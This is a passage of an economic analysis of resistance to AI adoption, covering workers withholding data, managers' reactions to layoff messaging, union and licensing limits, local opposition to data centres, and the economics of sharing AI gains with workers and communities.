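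Cullen and colleagues then described three policies to the workers who had seen the video. The most popular was owning and selling their own work data, which about 70 percent liked. But 69 percent would not give up any pay for a policy they supported. Nobody in the experiment received ownership of their data, so it did not test whether ownership would make people share more. The sample was also unusual, as 72 percent said they managed someone.

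In the same paper's model, holding back can be rational. Suppose a worker produces $100 of value an hour and bargaining gives the worker half, or $50. The firm then trains an AI on the worker's records, and the AI can produce $60 an hour on its own. The worker now adds only $40, so the wage falls to $20. The most popular remedy, giving each worker the right to refuse, fails if colleagues' records are just as good, because the firm can train the AI on those instead. If the workers own the records jointly, their refusal would leave the firm with no AI, so the wage returns to $50. If the AI could produce $120 an hour, the group would bargain over that larger sum and each worker could get $60.

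Joint ownership resembles gainsharing because a group receives the payment, but it also lets the group refuse, which a bonus plan does not. The model leaves out disagreements within the group, which have been bitter at Samsung.

Better evidence that payment changes behaviour comes from football factories in Pakistan. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which David Atkin and others gave factories a cheaper way of cutting material. Few factories adopted it, partly because workers misinformed the owners about its value. The cutters were paid by the piece, and the new method slowed them down at first. Atkin's team then offered one cutter and one printer in each factory about a month's earnings if they showed the owner that they could use the method, and adoption rose significantly. However, the payment only had to make up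 for the trouble of learning the method, not for a lost job, because the method saved material rather than labour.

### Managers who hold back

Merritt and colleagues ran an experiment in November 2025 with about 2,000 managers, half in the United States and half in Britain. Each manager watched one of three two-minute videos. The first summarized evidence that AI raises productivity, the second summarized evidence that it replaces workers, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies.

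The video about job losses reduced managers' willingness to adopt AI or argue for it at work by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two-thirds of the managers who watched it scored below the neutral group's average, compared with about half of the neutral group. The video also reduced their hiring plans by 0.2 standard deviations. It made them more cautious about both AI and hiring, especially if they had been expecting to hire, rather than leading them to replace people with software.

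The productivity video had no clear effect on average, probably because most managers already thought well of AI, but it did make managers whose teams rarely used AI more willing to argue for it. A company that announces layoffs because of AI could therefore discourage its own managers from using it, and talking more about productivity might not reverse that.

The managers gave these answers minutes after watching a video, and the effect may fade. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, a politician's statement about AI had no effect on policy views two months later. Around three-quarters of the managers also said their teams already used AI at least a few times a week, about 70 percent expected use to grow over the next year, and more than 83 percent said they were unlikely to halt adoption. Reluctance on this scale would probably slow the growth of AI use without reversing it. But only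 13 percent expected AI mainly to replace labour, so opinion could change a good deal if layoffs became common. Merritt and colleagues did not test whether a bonus or a job guarantee for the team would restore managers' enthusiasm.

### Unions and rules that stop particular uses

A union with a contractual say over a technology can block it for years, but only where the union has members. The East Coast dock contract rules out fully automated equipment until 2030. Hyundai's union demanded a similar veto over robots and did not get it. Few American private-sector workers belong to a union, so a typical American office can adopt AI without a union's agreement.

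Governments have limited driverless vehicles mainly for safety reasons. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026), California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways that month after several entered a construction closure. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide, but its cars still give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Sharing Waymo's profits with taxi drivers would not have prevented these restrictions.

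Attempts to protect jobs by limiting driverless vehicles have been less successful. In 2023 and 2024, California's governor vetoed Teamsters-backed bills that would have required a trained person on board heavy driverless trucks. Professional licensing has been more effective. In 2025 Illinois barred AI from providing therapy and limited licensed therapists to using it for tasks such as paperwork. The law also protects therapists' jobs, whatever its sponsors intended.

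### Data centres that opponents blocked or delayed

Several organizations count the data centres that local opposition has stopped. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports the cancellations found by the research platform Heatmap Pro. Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, also includes projects that opponents have only delayed in its *Q1 2026* (2026) report. A May article in Fortune (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) report the tracker's other figures. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports the latest count, by the climate company Relae.

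| Period | Projects | Value | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6 cancelled | Not given | Heatmap Pro |
| 2025 | At least 25 cancelled | Not given | Heatmap Pro |
| 2025 | At least 48 blocked or delayed | $156 billion | 10a Labs |
| January–March 2026 | At least 75 blocked or delayed | About $130 billion | 10a Labs |
| April–June 2026 | 45 blocked or delayed | $68 billion | 10a Labs |
| July–September 2026 | 16 cancelled | $64 billion | Relae |

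Relae counts only cancellations, so its 16 projects are not comparable with the 45, and the lower number does not mean that opposition faded. Relae's total was up from seven in the same quarter of 2025. Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 and stopped four more with zoning bans, and the developers withdrew the other five.

Even so, opponents have become more effective. 10a Labs has identified 843 opposition groups in 49 states, and one petition against a project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures. In July 2026 New York imposed the first statewide moratorium on data centers, a one-year pause while officials write rules to protect residents and the environment, according to CBS News' *New York enacts country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). The moratorium halted $10 billion of development, according to the headline of Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs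 First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026).

Opponents do not always win. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, and construction began weeks later, according to Fortune.

### Investment over the same months

Companies started work on far more data centres during the wave of opposition than before it. In *Data Center Report*, Guckes and Bell (2026) put American data-centre construction spending at $81.5 billion in the first half of 2026, more than the $72.5 billion for all of 2025. Industrial Info Resources (2026) reports that four of the largest technology companies expect to invest about $710 billion in American data centres in 2026, nearly double the 2025 figure. In the eight main North American markets, construction rose 24.8 percent in the first half of 2026, according to CBRE (2026), a property company. CBRE attributes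 a slight dip at the end of 2025 to delays in getting power.

Opponents blocked or delayed 120 data centre projects in six months, by 10a Labs' count, while developers broke ground on 116. Many of the 120 might never have opened anyway. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that opposition mostly kills speculative projects that have no equipment on order and no agreement to connect to the grid. In April, large users, mostly data centres, had requests in for more than 410 gigawatts from the main Texas grid, where peak demand has never exceeded about 85. Maine's legislature passed a statewide ban, which the governor vetoed, but developers had planned less than 5 megawatts there.

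Knuhtsen and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells forecasts of data-centre capacity. Over six months, its forecast for the end of 2026 changed by about 1 percent for centres that the largest technology companies build themselves, and by less than 5 percent for centres that others build and lease out. The firm has an interest in defending its forecast, but it reviews individual sites and satellite images, which is better than adding up press releases.

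However, a forecast for 2026 would miss much of the effect of opposition. SemiAnalysis itself says that a data centre can take more than four years from land purchase to opening, so a project that a town refuses today might not have opened until 2029 or 2030. The article also appeared in June, before New York's moratorium and the third-quarter cancellations.

Opposition can also delay a well-funded project and make it cleaner. Oracle and the developer Stack Infrastructure are planning a campus in New Mexico, originally to be powered by its own gas turbines. In March 2026 the state land office refused to let the gas pipeline cross its land. That month state regulators, who had received about 7,155 comments, ordered a public hearing and postponed their decision on the turbines. In April Oracle replaced the turbines with fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons of nitrogen oxides a year instead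 of the nearly 500 the first plan would have allowed. But the fuel cells still depend on the pipeline, and SemiAnalysis now expects first power in 2029, about two years after the delivery Oracle was still promising for the first half of 2027. Missing paperwork and federal pipeline rules caused part of the delay.

Some data center construction has moved to new areas. Steele (2026), in *Data center demand exceeds expectations*, finds that newer markets outside the established hubs hold 77 percent of the North American construction pipeline. Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'* describes a service that helps developers avoid hostile places by studying social media and local reactions to earlier projects. Opposition explains only part of this shift, because cheap land and available power also draw builders to new areas.

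How much resistance lowers total capacity depends on whether blocked projects are built elsewhere. Suppose, hypothetically, that developers would open 10 gigawatts of capacity every six months and opposition blocks a fifth of it. If each blocked project opens somewhere else six months later, the country stays 2 gigawatts behind, with 48 gigawatts instead of 50 after five periods. If the blocked projects are never built, it has 40 gigawatts by then.

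Long waits for equipment make the smaller loss more likely. Transformers, switchgear and similar equipment often take 40 to 60 weeks or more to arrive, an executive at the data-centre developer Hut 8 told Construction Dive (2026). When equipment limits how much anyone can build, another project can take a cancelled one's place in the queue. But only about 1 percent of existing capacity is vacant, according to Steele, so any loss of capacity that opponents do cause is likely to make computing more expensive for everyone who uses AI.

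### Whether sharing would speed deployment or slow it

An employer gains from paying workers to cooperate only if their resistance would cost it more than the payment. Suppose an AI system would save $1 million a year with the staff's full help but $700,000 if they hold back. An employer that gives them 20 percent of the savings to cooperate keeps $800,000, which is $100,000 more than if they held back. But if holding back costs only 3 percent of the savings, the employer keeps $970,000 without sharing and $800,000 with it. Cullen and colleagues' result was about 3 percent for real survey data and 35 percent for stated intentions, so the case for sharing depends heavily on which better predicts behaviour at work. Neither number measures lost savings, but workers' real behaviour in the experiment gives employers little reason to pay.

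Sharing gains with workers can also make some systems unprofitable to buy. For example, a Scanlon plant that pays workers 75 percent of the labour saving would turn down a machine whose lease costs more than the remaining 25 percent. A plan that shares only what is left after paying for the technology avoids this problem, and the contrast between the French and Peruvian profit-sharing laws suggests that such a plan is less likely to reduce investment.

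Delay costs a data-centre developer far more, so the developer has more reason to pay. The 45 projects that 10a Labs counted in the second quarter were worth about $1.5 billion each. If one of them would earn $150 million a year after costs, a month's delay would cost its owner $12.5 million, enough to pay $1,250 to each of 10,000 nearby households. A large payment would therefore make sense if it shortened a dispute by a few months.

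Money has limits here too, since many opponents object to water use or emissions. A developer has little reason to offer anything where residents cannot stop the project, as in Saline. Where the local government can refuse a permit, residents have leverage much like that of the West Coast longshoremen in 1960, who could demand payment because employers needed their agreement.

### Software that spreads faster than contracts

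A union can bargain over robots before they arrive. Hyundai, for example, negotiates with its Korean union every year and plans to put its first humanoid robots to work in 2028. A data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), and much longer to plan, so a town has time to organize against it.

Software gives people much less time to respond. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and three years later most managers in Merritt and colleagues' survey had teams that used AI every week. Kaiser Steel's committee took more than two years to design its plan, and the current dock contract runs for six years. An AI company can change what its product does several times within one contract. A bonus formula that adjusts its baseline for every major change would soon pay out little.

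Workers can bargain for terms that do not depend on a particular tool and so could be in force before the next system arrives. General Motors' fixed yearly raise was one such term, and a guarantee against layoffs or joint ownership of work data would be others.

Workplace restrictions on AI would still apply only to what the employer controls. In early 2025, 60 percent of the workers in Cullen and colleagues' sample had work-related material in AI accounts that their employer did not provide. These workers had brought AI into their jobs without waiting for a manager or a union to agree.
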